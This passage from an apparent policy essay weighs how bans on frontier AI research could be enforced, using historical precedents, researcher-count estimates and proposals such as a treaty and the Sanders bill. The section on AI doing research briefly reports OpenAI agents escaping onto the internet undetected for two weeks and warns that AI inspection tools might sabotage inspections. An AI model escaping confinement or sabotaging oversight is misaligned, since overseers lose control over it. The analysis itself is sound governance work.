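Several of these measures have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Reporters and rumours exposed most of the known breaches in earlier cases, which suggests that paying informants could work better than relying on inspectors alone.

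Reviewing training runs is the most promising way to deal with small secret experiments. If a group working in secret wants to use its discovery on a large monitored cluster, inspectors can compare the method with a list of known ones and ask where it came from. A government with its own hidden data centre would escape this check, and Scher considers such centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

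There might be few enough researchers to monitor. Scher's estimates of how many people could contribute to frontier AI research range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts, but he considers tens of thousands reasonable. He also suggests that criminalising the research would cut effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, partly because investors would leave and the work would carry a stigma.

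This figure is an informal guess, and Scher calls it speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced. The reductions measured in earlier cases were smaller. The restrictions on embryonic stem cell research seem to have cut output by a little over half at worst. A worldwide criminal ban would be harsher, so a cut of 90 per cent is conceivable, but the earlier cases do not confirm it. If 20,000 people do frontier research now, Scher's range would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 at work.

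The remaining few could still matter, because an algorithm can't be withdrawn once it is published. Suppose that 20,000 people know enough to find a forbidden algorithm, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing it. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 per cent. Publishing one minor improvement would do little harm, but publishing an important one could do much more.

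### When AI systems do the research

Every restriction in the historical cases applied to people. When restrictions worked, they did so because scientists wanted grants, publications and their colleagues' respect, and feared prison. But AI systems already write most of the code at some leading laboratories, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

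Until AI models can do the research themselves, a secret project needs both chips and rare human experts, who may talk, resign or accept a reward for informing. After that, it needs only chips and a capable enough model. A thief could copy a stolen model to get as many researchers as the available chips could run. Replacing the human experts would remove the source of information that exposed Martin Cline and the UCSF scientists.

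It might also make some monitoring easier. Reading everything an AI model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages, and AI tools could scan a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its secrets. But users may disguise forbidden work, and Scher warns that these tools could be tricked or might even sabotage the inspection.

An AI system could also break a rule that its owners meant to obey, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped onto the internet. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office supporting the bill, says that more than a thousand agents were involved and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Research rules have mostly been written for experiments that somebody decides to do. If a law punishes only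 deliberate acts, there might be nobody to punish when an AI system breaks a rule this way. This is an argument for punishing recklessness too, as the Sanders bill would.

### Two readings of the history

Some researchers think the past gives grounds for optimism about restraint. Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, which counted abandoned nuclear programmes, also lists many other technologies that people held back for very different reasons. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that technologies can stall for reasons other than scientific difficulty, and that lawyers and governments can influence some of those reasons.

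AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower kind of case, in which somebody could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The research group's case studies cover three technologies:

- Geoengineering means cooling the planet deliberately, for instance by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
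- Nuclear power became about ten times more expensive to build in the United States because of safety regulation.
- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics committees and medical opinion discouraged them, and nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Even during a pandemic, drug companies did not infect volunteers in defiance of regulators.

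Maas and AI Impacts both give reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same course. Maas found that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from every model, and several of them compete. AI Impacts thinks the greatest weakness of its own cases is that nobody could easily have collected the profits. An oil company that cooled the planet would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit, whereas an AI company can charge for its product. Society can also survive one badly run power station, but perhaps not one badly built superintelligence. Taboos can collapse quickly too. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold.

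Other critics say that restrictions send research abroad or out of sight. The cases partly support this, since relocation made several earlier restrictions less effective, though not useless. But a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous system cannot work if that much research escapes it.

Another objection is that analogies between AI and older technologies are too weak to learn from. Most of this argument concerns nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and reports the usual complaints: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead the field, and experts disagree about the risks. She replies that the analogy's failures can be useful because they show which nuclear policies would not transfer to AI.

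In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose avoids the Baruch Plan's main fault, because the United States would give up its lead in AI and share control with China. They acknowledge, however, that neither government is yet worried enough to agree.

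### Which proposals resemble rules that held

Amodei's waiting period most resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. It is short, applies to few groups and lets most research continue, and one of the people asking for it would have to obey it. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see which model an engineer uses inside a company. Resident evaluators would help, provided the company does not get to decide whether a new model is significantly better, the way NIAID let EcoHealth judge its own experiments. The waiting period may also be easy to obey because it delays so little.

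The treaty's limits on computing resemble the rule against growing embryos past 14 days and the controls on chips for China. Anyone can count operations or chips, and developers need the equipment. If algorithms kept improving, the treaty's authorities would have to keep lowering their thresholds, just as officials had to tighten the chip rules.

The ban on research has worse precedents. Szilard's secrecy pact of 1939 and the NSA's early attempts to control academic cryptography both failed. Both tried to limit what scientists could publish, and scientists have resisted such limits more than safety rules. Gregory Breit's committee succeeded in limiting publication with the help of journal editors, but AI researchers now post many papers online themselves. In the United States, a rule against publishing algorithms would also face the free-speech objections that undermined the encryption controls.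 A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend in court, but inspectors would struggle to find small experiments.

Researchers have obeyed some criminal bans of the kind the Sanders bill proposes. British embryologists have obeyed their limit on the age of embryos for more than thirty years, but an inspector can tell how old an embryo is. The bill's clause on precursor traits is more like the badly worded state cloning bills of 1997. If it became law, cautious companies that feared prison might abandon harmless work, much as NIH stopped safe tuberculosis studies in 2025. The bill's pause on advanced development would end only when a new agency had its rules ready. A similar rule made American embryo research wait for a federal ethics board, and it stayed in force for 13 years after the board ceased to exist.
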